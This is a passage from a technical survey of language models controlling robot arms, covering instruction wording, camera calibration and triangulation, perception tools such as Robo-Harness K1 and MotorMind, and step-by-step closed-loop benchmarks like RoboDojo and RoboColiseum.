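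### Rewording the instruction

Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by rephrasing instructions without changing their meaning. They used tasks that mostly involve picking out the right object and kept the layouts the same. Each model attempted each case once.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
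| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

These drops are larger than one might expect from models that handle paraphrases easily in conversation. But rewording reduced Astra's performance less than any of the other four changes in the test, which included different lighting and moved cameras.

A trained robot policy can pass a test made only of paraphrases because it ignores the instruction altogether. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou et al., 2025) alters the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings in the LIBERO tasks. Under these changes, the success rates of policies that had scored above 90% on the standard version fell as low as zero, and their movements stayed the same even when the instruction was corrupted into nonsense. To show that a robot is following language, a tester also has to change the instruction so that the correct action changes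 with it.

*Astranomy*, a study by Yang, Khetan and Zhang at the chip company NVIDIA, found little difference in Astra's success between vague and standard instructions, according to reports that circulated in October 2026. The Chinese article *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (虎嗅网, 2026) says this result is for Astra working as an agent, with OpenAI's Codex software keeping track of the context and supplying tools. Astra's overall success rate in that mode was 74.8%. The article gives no separate figures for the two wordings, so it is unclear how small the difference was.

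The benchmark was RoboLab, on which NVIDIA compares systems at three levels of language specificity. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the drops that Huang and colleagues measured, since a paraphrase differs from a vague request, and the tasks and the software around the model differed too. A benchmark's requests can also be only so vague, because an automatic scorer needs one right answer for every task. If a table holds one banana and one bowl, "tidy up the fruit" has one sensible reading, and a model that looks at the scene will find it. This excludes cases like the two tumblers, where only the speaker knows the right answer, and vagueness should reduce performance most in those cases.

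### Words or a demonstration

The roboticist Chris Paxton argued in August 2026, in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, that language underspecifies tasks and that a demonstration specifies them better. The tumbler example makes this plausible. A ten-second video of someone putting the glass down shows which glass to move, where the fingers go, how slowly the glass descends and where it ends up. Few people could write all that down, and hardly anyone knows the height at which they let go of a glass. A video doesn't show the grip force, but a recording from a robot arm with force sensors would. The pot test also fits the argument, because a video would have shown the handles.

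Toropov's results also offer some support. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts when it chose its own movements, but in only 25% of attempts at an easier test when it had to choose among ready-made motions from written descriptions. The quality of the ready-made motions may explain part of the gap, but a short written label is also a poor description of a movement.

Astra's record on tasks that depend on language is the main evidence against Paxton. *RoboDojo* (2026), the paper introducing the benchmark, describes its eight "Open" tasks as having unfamiliar goals that require skills the training data already contains in other contexts. Astra succeeded in 31% of its attempts, while none of the nine trained policies ranked directly below it overall exceeded 5%. Those policies' training data included the necessary movements, so their failures suggest that they couldn't determine what the new goals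 required. For stacking blocks in a stated order, a sentence specifies everything that matters about the goal.

The comparison slightly favours Astra, because its prompt included task descriptions that the trained policies never received. Astra's lead may therefore come partly from having a better-specified goal. That weakens the case for Astra over the policies, but it also supports using language, since a few extra lines of text were enough to specify the goal more fully.

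Demonstrations leave things out too. A recording of someone putting a tumbler in one spot doesn't show whether the spot mattered, or whether any clean glass would have done. It is very hard to show the meaning of words such as "any", "unless" and "or" on film. Worked examples lowered Astra's success rate on RoboDojo, and Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the examples may have misled it in a similar way, because it carried positions over to scenes where they no longer applied.

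So Paxton seems right about contact and movement, but less so about goals. Written instructions are the better starting point for a job with conditions and exceptions. A recording is worth adding when the robot has the right goal but keeps getting the grip or the motion wrong.

### Writing the goal down

The easiest improvement is to put the success condition in the prompt. For RoboDojo's pick-up task, Zhang and colleagues told Astra that the attempt counted only if the right object rose at least 10 cm. Where the benchmark also required both arms to return to their starting poses, the prompt included that requirement, which nobody would guess from the instruction. For the tumbler, the condition could read: "One tumbler is upright on the table, at least 10 cm from every edge. The fingers are open and 5 cm clear of it. The tumbler has not moved for two seconds. Everything else on the table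 is where it was."

The last sentence of that condition is easy to forget. According to 虎嗅网's summary of the research, Astra tends to follow the user's instruction but overlook unintended changes to the surroundings. On RoboDojo's tower-building task, it knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block.

The prompt should also name the contact points for any object that should be held in a particular place, such as a pot by both handles, a bowl by its rim, or a tumbler around the middle. A person has to write these hints, which is reasonable for a dozen familiar objects but not for a whole house. It makes sense to start with the objects the robot has already mishandled.

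If the model can ask questions, it can find out the values that only the speaker knows. Astra could not ask in Zhang and colleagues' setup because it had to either move or give up on every turn. Adding a tool that sends a question to the user is simple, but a robot that asks about everything is tiresome. A sensible rule is to ask when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the loss from a mistake, exceeds the loss from stopping to ask. If the job takes three minutes and the two tumblers are equally likely, a guess wastes 90 seconds on average, while a question takes perhaps 15. If the model is 98% sure, a guess wastes under four seconds on average, so it should proceed without asking. When a mistake could break something, a question is worthwhile even if the chance of guessing wrong is much lower.

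The software should require a check before it accepts the model's report that the task is done. In both simulated benchmarks, the simulator decides whether an attempt succeeded, but a real kitchen has no simulator to do this. Huang and colleagues have the model write down the visible result it expects from each action and compare it with the next pictures. For the final check, the arm should first back away, because the gripper can hide a badly placed glass from the camera or even be holding it up. The model can then use new pictures to check each item in the written condition, which gives it a specific error to correct if, for example, the glass is 4 cm from the edge.

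## Finding the target from camera images

A model has to convert points in an image into positions in the room before it can tell that a glass stands 4 cm from the edge of a table or send a gripper to it. Leading models can usually name the right object and point to it in the image. Converting that point into a position takes geometry, and small geometric errors are enough to make the gripper miss the object.

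### From a pixel to a position

To a good approximation, a camera is a box with a pinhole. Light travels in a straight line from each point in the scene, through the hole, to the sensor. If a point is a distance *Z* in front of the camera and appears in pixel column *u*, its sideways distance from the camera's axis is

$$X = \frac{(u - c)\,Z}{f}$$

Here *c* is the column at the centre of the image and *f* is the focal length, measured in pixels. The same formula with rows instead of columns gives the offset up or down the image. (Real lenses also bend straight lines a little, and software has to undo that first.)

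The result is relative to the camera, but the arm needs a position relative to its own base. So software rotates the point to match the camera's orientation *R* and adds the camera's position *t*:

$$p_{\text{robot}} = R\,p_{\text{camera}} + t$$

Calibration means measuring *f*, *c*, *R* and *t* for a particular camera and robot.

Suppose a camera hangs 1.05 m above a table and points straight down at a spot 50 cm in front of the robot. The top of the picture faces away from the robot, the focal length is 600 pixels, and the image centre is at column 320, row 240. The top of a 5 cm block is 1 m from the camera and appears at column 470, row 180, which is 150 pixels to the right of the image centre and 60 pixels above it. The top of the block is therefore 150 × 1/600 = 0.25 m to the right of the camera's axis and 60 × 1/600 = 0.10 m further from the robot. In the robot's coordinates, it is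 60 cm forward, 25 cm to the right and 5 cm above the table.

If the model marks a spot five pixels off, the estimated target position is off by 5 × 1/600 m, or about 8 mm. A gripper that opens to 8 cm has 15 mm to spare on each side of the block, so it will still grasp it. But a peg that fits its hole with half a millimetre to spare on each side would miss, because the error is about sixteen times that clearance.

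If the software also puts the block 1.05 m away instead of 1 m, the calculated sideways position grows from 25 cm to 26.25 cm. If the pixel error points the same way, the gripper ends up 21 mm off and one finger comes down on the block. The height error is larger, because the software now places the top of the block at table level. A gripper told to close 2.5 cm below the top will therefore aim for a point under the table. With the opposite depth error, it closes 2.5 cm above the block.

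Estimating depth is the hard part because a pixel in a colour image gives only a direction. A 5 cm block 1 m away and a 10 cm block 2 m away can both look 30 pixels wide. Even if the model knows the nearer block's true size, misjudging its width by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 3 cm. If an object rests on a table of known height, software can calculate where the line of sight meets the table, but this fails when the object is in the air or on top of something else.

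A second camera makes it possible to locate a point by triangulation, since the lines of sight from the two cameras should cross at the object. If the cameras sit side by side, 20 cm apart, a block 1 m away shifts by 120 pixels between the two pictures, and a five-pixel mistake in that shift changes the estimated distance by about 4 cm. If the second camera instead views the table from the side, at right angles to the first, distance from the first camera appears as sideways position in its picture, and a five-pixel mistake changes the estimate by only 8 mm. But the model must then mark the same physical point in two pictures that look quite different.

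### What calibration and depth are worth

In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' scores drop without this information. They ran GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download, on the 42 RoboDojo tasks. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

| What the model received | Astra | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
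|---|---|---|
| Colour images, calibration and depth | 55.83 | 35.89 |
| Colour images and calibration | 55.04 | 31.39 |
| Colour images only | 31.29 | 9.13 |

Calibration mattered far more than depth because it lets the model triangulate. Astra's figures in this comparison come from only one episode per task. In a run with six episodes per task, depth raised Astra's score from 51.90 to 56.76, so the benefit may be closer to five points than to one, though scores still vary by several points at that sample size. Depth helped more on the precision tasks, raising Qwen's success rate from 2% to 19% and Astra's from 21% to 29%.

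The simulator supplied perfect depth. According to Yuan and colleagues, readings from real depth cameras can vary or go missing even when nothing in the scene moves. In their trials on a real robot, the models had a depth camera, so the finding that models can manage without one comes from simulation.

In one successful episode without depth, while putting three test tubes in a rack, Qwen marked a tube's cap in two views and wrote a short program to find the point closest to both lines of sight. Projected back into the images, that point fell 0.46 and 1.94 pixels from the marks, good evidence that both marks were on the same cap. Most models are much less reliable at marking the same point in two views. The triangulation tool rejects requests when the marks disagree too much, and it rejected 31.5% of requests even from GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the lowest rejection rate. The calculation itself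 is now much less of a problem. Earlier Qwen models made mistakes, such as reversing the camera-to-robot transform, in 47% to 82% of their geometric calculations, compared with 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Why a cursor helped more than a depth map

Berman and colleagues gave models several visual aids in their July 2026 tests. The most useful one for the simulated arm was a cursor, a small red X on the gripper camera's picture. The model could move the cursor and ask which object was under it and how far away that object was. Claude Mythos Preview tried ten of the kitchen chores, and in five attempts at each it succeeded three times (6%) without the cursor and 16 times (32%) with it. Every model improved a lot with the cursor.

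Depth maps, which show distance as colour or brightness, and segmentation overlays, which colour in and label each object, made little difference to the arm's performance. For the four-legged robot, a "compass", a line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees, clearly helped most and raised every model's score. A depth overlay slightly lowered the stronger models' scores. Replacing the robot's forward view with a camera behind and above it raised Mythos Preview's navigation score by 10.7 points out of 100 but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.6 points.

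Berman and colleagues suggest that depth maps contain the right information but in too diffuse a form, and that models mainly need help with orientation. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a depth map spreads 2 m over 256 shades, each shade covers about 8 mm, so a model that misjudges a shade by ten steps is off by about 8 cm. The cursor instead returns a number for the point that matters. A segmentation overlay mostly identifies objects, which recent models already do fairly well.

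Some of the gain may also have come from the gripper camera's closer view, since the cursor condition turned that camera on as well. The cursor's distances were presumably exact, because they came from a simulator. All the models in these tests predate Astra, which may need less of this help. In a related experiment, the older Claude models did better when a written description of the scene replaced the pictures, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, so the newer models were already extracting more spatial detail from images.

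Visual aids can also mislead a model. Opus 4.6 steered a real four-legged robot using a camera view with a crosshair drawn on it. In one run, the crosshair helped the model detect that the robot was drifting off line in a hallway. In another, the model reasoned that a small trash can was safely out of the way because it appeared to the left of the crosshair. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

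### Robo-Harness K1 and measurement on request

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the principle behind the cursor to a whole set of tools in *Robo-Harness K1*, released in September 2026 and revised in November. They started from the problem that a model can recognise an object but fail to locate it. In one task, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, given only pictures, named the correct bowl and plate, then sent the gripper back and forth across 14 cm in six consecutive commands, each meant to centre the gripper over the bowl.

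K1 still shows the model ordinary colour pictures, but the harness also has depth and calibration, and the model can request measurements:

- The model types a description such as "black bowl", software outlines the candidates in the picture, and the model picks one.
- For any pixel the model selects, software applies the two formulas above and returns the position in the robot's coordinates. It can also measure the distance between two objects.
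- A visual anchor is a marked point on an object that software follows from picture to picture. Its coordinates stay current as things move, and the harness warns the model if it loses the point.
- A separate network proposes up to three ways to grasp the object and draws them on the picture. The model chooses one and makes the approach itself.

On 60 matched cases from LIBERO-PRO, an altered version of the LIBERO tasks, K1 raised Gemini's success rate from 16.7% to 71.7% and Astra's from 63.3% to 93.3%. The gains were largest on tasks that depend on spatial relations, where Gemini went from 5% to 75% and Astra from 45% to 90%. Astra's time per attempt rose from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes.

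These gains don't come from better perception alone. K1 also changed the motion commands and the memory, and it used the simulator to check whether the task was complete. If the model wrongly declared a task finished, K1 rejected the claim and let it continue, whereas the picture-only runs ended there. Li, Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects in 30 cases with Gemini:

| | Without completion check | With completion check |
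|---|---|---|
| Without perception tools | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| With perception tools | 30.0% | 70.0% |

Without the check, the tools tripled success, but more than half of the total gain appeared only when Gemini had both the tools and the check. A real kitchen has no such check, so 30% is probably the better guide to what the tools do alone. In a small trial on a real arm, Gemini succeeded in eight of nine attempts with K1 and one of nine with a basic interface. However, one of the bowl trials with K1 included outside help with judging completion and with the gripper's units.

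The full system succeeded 70% of the time. Removing one kind of tool at a time lowered success to 60% without grasp proposals, 57% without depth and geometry, 50% without object outlines and 40% without anchors. With 30 cases, only the larger drops mean much. Anchors probably matter because a measured position goes out of date as soon as the object moves.

Better measurement helped less on tasks with tight tolerances. On three kinds of arm, Gemini with K1 succeeded in every attempt at lifting and stacking cubes, but in only 45% to 60% of attempts at fitting a nut over a peg.

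### MotorMind and the model's own boxes

In *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, September 2026), the language model draws a labelled box around the target in each fixed camera's image, and ordinary software triangulates the target's position from the boxes. This is meant to remove the need for a depth tool or a separate object-detection network. A close view from the wrist camera can refine the estimate. The model then receives the offset to the target, along with its uncertainty and the disagreement between the views.

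The offset uses the same direction words as the model's commands, such as "forward" and "left", measured from the robot's base. This avoids a common confusion, because an object on the right of the picture may be on the robot's left if the camera faces the robot. The model replies with a short batch of actions, such as opening the gripper, moving forward 12.2 mm and descending. The software carries them out and reports what the arm actually did.

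With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, MotorMind succeeded in 66.7% of attempts on the standard LIBERO-PRO tasks and 53.8% of 240 attempts on altered ones. The best other system without task-specific training succeeded in 13.3% and 19.2%, respectively. Replacing Qwen with the stronger GPT-6 Sol raised MotorMind's success rate on the standard tasks to 83.3%. On a real arm, MotorMind with Qwen put a cube, a toy-sized piece of corn or a battery into a bowl or box in 95% of 120 trials. In half of those trials, a person moved or replaced an object partway through. The targets were several centimetres wide, which left room for positioning errors.

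K1 with Gemini scored 77% and MotorMind with Qwen about 55% on the two kinds of alteration that both teams tested, changed positions and changed tasks. But K1 also had exact depth, the completion check and a different model, so the comparison can't show which approach to perception is better. MotorMind failed most often by choosing the wrong object or location. Orientation was also a weakness. On 19 test questions where the right next action was a rotation, Qwen got none right and Astra got 12.

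### Choices when setting up a robot

A sensible starting point for one arm is two fixed cameras and one on the wrist. The fixed cameras should view the table from widely separated directions, for the reason given by the triangulation example, and the arm shouldn't block both at once. The wrist camera provides precision, since a five-pixel error at 10 cm is under a millimetre. Because it moves with the arm, software has to calculate positions from where the arm was when the picture was taken, so Yuan and colleagues store each image with its calibration and the robot's state.

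Calibration deserves more care than the choice of depth camera. If the camera turns by 1°, the calculated position of a target 1 m away shifts by 17 mm, and a 1 cm slip can add another 10 mm. Trained robot policies tolerate errors of this size. In *G³VLA* (2026), errors of up to 1 cm and 1°, together with small errors in the lens settings, lowered the success rate by less than half a percentage point. Such a policy runs in closed loop, whereas a language model that calculates a target once and moves there doesn't correct any of the error.

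Trained policies also fail under larger disturbances. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that even a policy designed to handle moved cameras performed poorly on a real arm once the cameras had shifted by more than 15°. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a simulated benchmark of hardware faults, a 2 cm error in the controller's estimate of the arm's position cut one policy's success from 96% to 47%. A simple test is to have the arm touch several marked spots on the table and measure the misses, and to repeat this whenever somebody bumps a camera.

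Software can do much of this work. The system in *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (2026) measures the camera's geometry, the lens distortion and the effect of its own commands before it starts. With changed grippers and camera mountings, it succeeded in 230 of 360 attempts at picking up and placing objects, compared with 76 for the best trained policy. Such a system also needs to measure the gripper's shape. This one assumed that fingertips close in a straight line, and it failed all 20 attempts with a gripper whose fingertips close along an arc.

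A depth camera is worth adding for cluttered tables and tight tolerances. The evidence favours letting the model query the depth at a point over showing it a depth image. Depth cameras often give bad readings on glass and shiny metal, so triangulation should remain available as a fallback.

In a simulator, the builder can also supply object coordinates as privileged state, which helps test movement separately from perception but is becoming less necessary. In *RoboUniverse-10K*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid the coordinates in 500 simulated tasks and gave each model one attempt, with camera images and joint readings. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 85.8% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 76.8% and GPT-6 Astra in 54.6%. About 80% of the leading models' failures came after the gripper had made contact. On a real robot, a fixture that always holds a part in the same place can legitimately supply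 its coordinates. For a peg with half a millimetre of clearance, a fixture may work better than a camera a metre away.

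## Moving step by step and checking each result

A position estimate that is a few centimetres off ruins a grasp if the arm moves once and stops. The same error does much less harm if the model gets new pictures after the motion and can try again. The benefit depends largely on what the software reports after each motion and how many corrections the model can make.

### The RoboDojo interface

Zhang and colleagues published the exact interface they used in September 2026 to test GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, where the simulated robot has two arms with two-finger grippers. Before each decision, the model receives pictures from three colour cameras, one at the head and one on each wrist. It also receives text giving the position, orientation and finger opening of both grippers, the joint angles, and the number of simulator steps left. It gets no depth readings.

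The model must then make exactly one call, either `move_eef` ("eef" for end-effector), which moves one or both arms, or `give_up`, which ends the attempt. A `move_eef` call can set as many as 14 numbers, seven for each arm, but the model includes only those it is changing, so lowering the right gripper takes one number. If the same call also changes the finger opening, the fingers move after the arm arrives.

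As the first section described, ordinary software rejects targets the arm can't reach, plans paths for the others and runs them at 25 joint positions a second. It also rejects targets outside fixed limits, such as a gripper height below 0.7 m. After any rejection, the model tries again with the same pictures. An accepted path of 50 positions takes two seconds, during which the model receives nothing. Control is therefore closed-loop only between motions, and if the object rolls away during one, the model can't detect this until it receives the next pictures.

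The next pictures come with an arrival check, such as "left 20 mm and 0.0 deg away". This measures how far the gripper ended up from where the model sent it. It doesn't show whether the target was right, so the gripper can stop within 2 mm of its target and still miss the object.

Each attempt ends after 100 model calls or when it reaches the simulator's step limit, whichever comes first. A motion uses simulator steps in proportion to its length, so a long reach uses more of them than a small correction.

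To save space, the software also keeps only the pictures from the two latest observations in the model's input, along with all the text. If another object later covers the target, the model has to rely on the positions and notes it wrote down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RoboDojo's memory tasks therefore test Astra and this rule together. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, let Astra call up any earlier observation by its number, without moving the robot.

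### An invented episode

The episode below is invented but follows the RoboDojo format. The right arm has to put a 5 cm red block into a bowl. Coordinates are in metres, with *x* pointing right, *y* away from the robot and *z* up, and the table top is at *z* = 0.75. The gripper value ranges from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open, 8 cm). The block is at *x* = 0.30, *y* = −0.10, but the model first estimates its position as 4 cm too close to the robot.

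| Call | Model's note | Targets for the right arm | What the software returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving above the red block, fingers open | x 0.30, y −0.14, z 0.90, gripper 1 | 4 mm from target. The block is near the edge of the wrist picture. |
| 2 | Going down to grasp | z 0.775, gripper 0 | 2 mm from target. The gripper reads 0.00 and the block has not moved. |
| 3 | The fingers closed on nothing. Rising to look again | z 0.90, gripper 1 | 3 mm from target. The block is about 4 cm beyond the fingers. |
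| 4 | Moving 4 cm further out | y −0.10 | 2 mm from target. The block is between the fingers in the wrist picture. |
| 5 | Going down to grasp | z 0.675 | Rejected, because *z* must be between 0.7 and 1.565. No motion and no new pictures. |
| 6 | Wrong height. The block's centre is at 0.775 | z 0.775, gripper 0 | 2 mm from target. The gripper reads 0.63. |
| 7 | The fingers stopped at about 5 cm, so they hold the block. Lifting | z 0.95 | 5 mm from target. The block hangs between the fingers. |
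| 8 | Moving over the bowl | x 0.10, y 0.02 | 6 mm from target. The block is above the bowl. |
| 9 | Lowering and letting go | z 0.80, gripper 1 | 2 mm from target. The block is in the bowl. |
| 10 | Backing away to check | z 0.95 | 3 mm from target. The bowl is in clear view with the block inside. |

The arm passed the arrival check after call 2 because it went exactly where the model had sent it. Only the finger opening and the pictures showed that the target was wrong. By call 5 the pictures of the missed grasp were gone, but the text still showed that the gripper had closed to 0.00 at *y* = −0.14, so the model had a reason not to try that spot again. Four of the ten calls went to the miss, the wrong height and their corrections.

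### What happened when the loop was disturbed

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Astra could cope when its pictures or motions were wrong. They used `general_pickup`, a RoboDojo task in which the robot must lift a named object at least 10 cm, and chose eight object layouts that Astra had already solved. Astra attempted each layout once under each disturbance, without being told what had changed.

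| Disturbance | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Pictures flipped top to bottom | 8 |
| Pictures mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Right wrist camera only | 3 |
| Random offset on every motion, 10 cm on average | 3 |
| Signs of all three position axes reversed | 4 |

In some attempts, the model recorded its corrections in its notes as it made them. With reversed axes, Astra sent the gripper towards a pair of scissors, and the next wrist picture showed the near edge of the table. Astra then noted that "the forward/back estimate was reversed". The new target was unreachable, but after more corrections Astra lifted the scissors on the 19th call. With random offsets, Astra noted on the second call that the position was off by 129 mm, a figure that came from the arrival check.

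With so few trials, only the large drops mean much. Astra had succeeded on 42 of the task's 50 layouts, or 84%. If each of the eight attempts had an 84% chance, six or fewer successes would occur about 37% of the time without any disturbance, so the two results of 6/8 could easily be luck. Four or fewer would occur about 3% of the time and three or fewer about 0.4%, so reversed axes, random offsets and the loss of two cameras very probably did hurt performance. This calculation is rough, because layouts that Astra had already solved may be easier than average. Even the perfect score with upside-down pictures is compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%.

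The test doesn't show why Astra succeeded when it did. Astra may have worked out what was wrong, or it may have kept trying until something worked. When the axes were reversed, the limits in the description of `move_eef` were reversed too, which was a clue. No trained policy went through the same disturbances, so nobody knows whether a language model handles them better than a trained policy.

Zhang and colleagues list the number of calls for three failures, which ended after 18, 22 and 25 calls, so the 100-call limit didn't stop them. In one, Astra had only the right wrist camera and spent fifteen calls rejecting a quadcopter, a wrench and a tape measure before it found the corkscrew it had to lift. With higher limits on calls and simulator steps, it succeeded on the same layout in 38 calls, using one arm to hold the camera and the other to grasp.

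### RoboColiseum

The October 2026 evaluation by Huang and colleagues, cited earlier for the pot test and the reworded instructions, ran four models on the simulated benchmark RoboColiseum in one closed-loop harness. (RoboColosseum, which Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in November, is a separate benchmark on real robots.) In *RoboColiseum*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.97 between scores in simulation and reality across 22 combinations of robot and task. Combinations that did well in the simulator therefore also tended to do well in reality, though the scores themselves may differ.

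The four original tracks test instruction following (ten tasks), spatial reasoning (eight), general manipulation (ten, including pouring, scooping and two-handed lifting) and robustness, which repeats the instruction tasks under five kinds of change. A task's score is the average credit for its intermediate steps, so a score of 0.47 does not mean that 47% of attempts succeeded. The overall score is the plain average of the four tracks.

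The harness differs from the RoboDojo one in two ways that matter here. Along with its goal, the model proposes several candidate motions, and software runs the best-ranked one that passes its checks. The model can also ask for depth readings, to which the simulator adds noise. Huang and colleagues ran each model once per case and compared the results with leading trained policies from the public ranking:

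| Rank | System | Overall | Instructions | Spatial | Manipulation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paimon (trained policy) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 2 | HiDream-O1-Embodied (trained policy) | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
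| 6 | DM0.5 (trained policy) | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 7 | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 8 | GigaBrain-0.7 (trained policy) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Every listed policy beat every language model on general manipulation, and Paimon's lead over Opus 5.5 was 0.19. The language models stayed close overall only because they were better at instructions and spatial relations. (Argon ran at a lower reasoning setting than the others because its responses were too slow.)

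In the manipulation track, Astra scored 0.86 at opening a door and 0.83 at putting a block in a box, but 0.11 at pouring workpieces, 0.07 at clearing a desktop and zero at continuous sorting. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor judgement of affordances, as in the pot test. Another likely reason is that the model can't interrupt a motion when a cable connector jams or a bowl slips, so its check comes too late. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) supports this explanation. Its prompt required the model to check pictures before and after every action and to log the expected and actual outcomes, but the model still handled contact poorly, even though it made good decisions about the task.

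Some misses also can't be corrected. In a separate trial by Huang and colleagues, Astra tried to put a coin in a box but missed the slot and left the coin flat on the lid. It had plenty of chances to try again but never managed to pick the coin up.

Checking also depends on usable camera images. When Huang and colleagues added noise, dropped frames and partly covered the lenses, Sol's score on the instruction tasks fell from 0.96 to 0.18, Astra's from 0.99 to 0.68, and Opus 5.5's from 0.97 to 0.76.

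### Removing feedback, depth and history

Huang and colleagues removed parts of the loop one at a time to see which ones matter. They used Astra on ten instruction tasks with one run each, except in the history test, which used four layouts of a task where the robot puts a block in a box.

| What they removed | Successes with it | Successes without it | Average decisions, with and without | Average robot steps, with and without |
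|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of requested against actual motion | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 16.7 and 35.6 | 119 and 146 |
| Depth readings | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 16.7 and 21.0 | 119 and 158 |
| Record of earlier decisions and results | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 27.5 and 66.5 | 229 and 355 |

The drop from nine successes to eight could be chance. But without the motion summary, Astra also needed twice as many decisions, and the average attempt took 58 minutes instead of 33, which is better evidence that the summary helped. Astra still received the pictures and the robot's measured position, so it could have calculated the same gap itself, but having software do the subtraction seems to have saved it a good deal of fruitless replanning.

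*Inhabitant* (2026), which had Claude Opus 5.5 control simulated human bodies instead of robots, found much the same. Without measurements, the model solved only two fewer tasks, but it needed about 50% more tries and its bodies collided with things roughly twice as often. The model could see from pictures that a try had failed, but not by how much. When the model also wasn't told whether it had solved the task, its success rate fell from 85% to 70%.

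Touch feedback also helped more as numbers than as images. On five simulated tasks that depend on contact, Zhou and colleagues found that Astra succeeded 14% of the time with camera images alone. Adding images from touch sensors in the gripper raised the success rate to 30%, and giving the measured forces as text raised it to 50%. Trained robot policies don't reliably use written feedback this way. In *RoboThink* (2026), adding a description of the motion error to a policy's instruction made the policy perform worse until further training taught it to respond.

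Depth made a modest difference in Huang and colleagues' test, as it did in the RoboDojo comparison described in the previous section. How to supply it is less settled than that section's evidence suggested. Zhou and colleagues tested Astra with 40 attempts per setting. It succeeded 19 times with colour pictures alone, 24 times when it could query the position of a chosen point, and 27 times with a full depth map. The gap of three successes between the last two is too small to show which is better, but the results are a reason to try both on a new robot.

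Removing the history had the clearest effect, even with only four layouts. In both failed attempts, the robot picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful placement until the run ended, after more than three hours each. The two successful attempts took about as long as with the history. A model with no record of what it has tried is likely to repeat an action whenever the scene looks the same, so it is sensible to keep at least a text log of every target and its result, even if the pictures have to be dropped.

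### Agent as Policy, and pipelines fixed in advance

The RoboDojo interface makes the model stop after every motion. In *Agent as Policy* (September 2026), Jia and colleagues gave the model more control, letting it choose when to take a picture, move or write a program to measure something. The model runs inside a coding tool such as OpenAI's Codex, which can execute programs. The robot is a real six-joint arm (two arms for folding towels) with a fixed overhead camera and a wrist camera that also measures depth. After each motion, the interface returns the new position and its distance from the target. An attempt may last two hours.

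Astra succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in seven of eight task setups. It built a pyramid and a pair of towers from six blocks in all ten attempts at each, turned six dice to a chosen face in all ten attempts, and threw an object at a target successfully in nine of ten. Its lowest success rate was three out of five, for folding both ends of a towel inwards at once. People judged success from the outcome and recordings. The average time per setup ranged from 11 to 51 minutes, and the average model cost from about $7 to $24 per successful attempt.

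In the assembly task, repeated measurement made up for imprecise camera estimates. Astra had to fit eight parts into four pairs, two of which leave less than 0.8 mm of room on each side. A single estimate from a camera a metre away could be off by ten times that, as the pixel example in the previous section showed, but Astra succeeded in eight of ten attempts. In one attempt, it wrote a program that fitted a flat surface to the depth readings on the head of a pin, estimated where the tip was, and computed a corrected gripper pose. The arm landed slightly off that pose, so Astra changed the requested pose and continued.

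In another attempt, a tube fell over when the gripper let go. Astra picked it up again with a 15° tilt so that it could lower the tube upright with its wrist angled near the table. It then withdrew the gripper to check that the tube was standing. To put the pin inside the tube, it enlarged a camera picture and lowered the pin a little at a time.

Jia and colleagues compared this with two systems that use a language model to build the robot's program beforehand. Graph as Policy assembles perception and movement skills into a fixed graph and refines it in simulation. ASPIRE writes and debugs a program in simulation, improves it on the real robot, and then freezes it. All three systems used Astra and the same robot software, and object positions changed at random between attempts. These are the results on the real robot:

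| Task | Graph as Policy | ASPIRE | Agent as Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling two pairs | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assembling four pairs | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Building a pyramid | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

ASPIRE's programs had succeeded in 70 of 75 simulated runs of these tasks, so they worked well when conditions matched what their author had prepared for. A frozen program can recover from a fallen tube only if its author anticipated that. Graph as Policy usually failed earlier, when its vision missed an object or its software found no joint angles for a pose, and the graph ended there.

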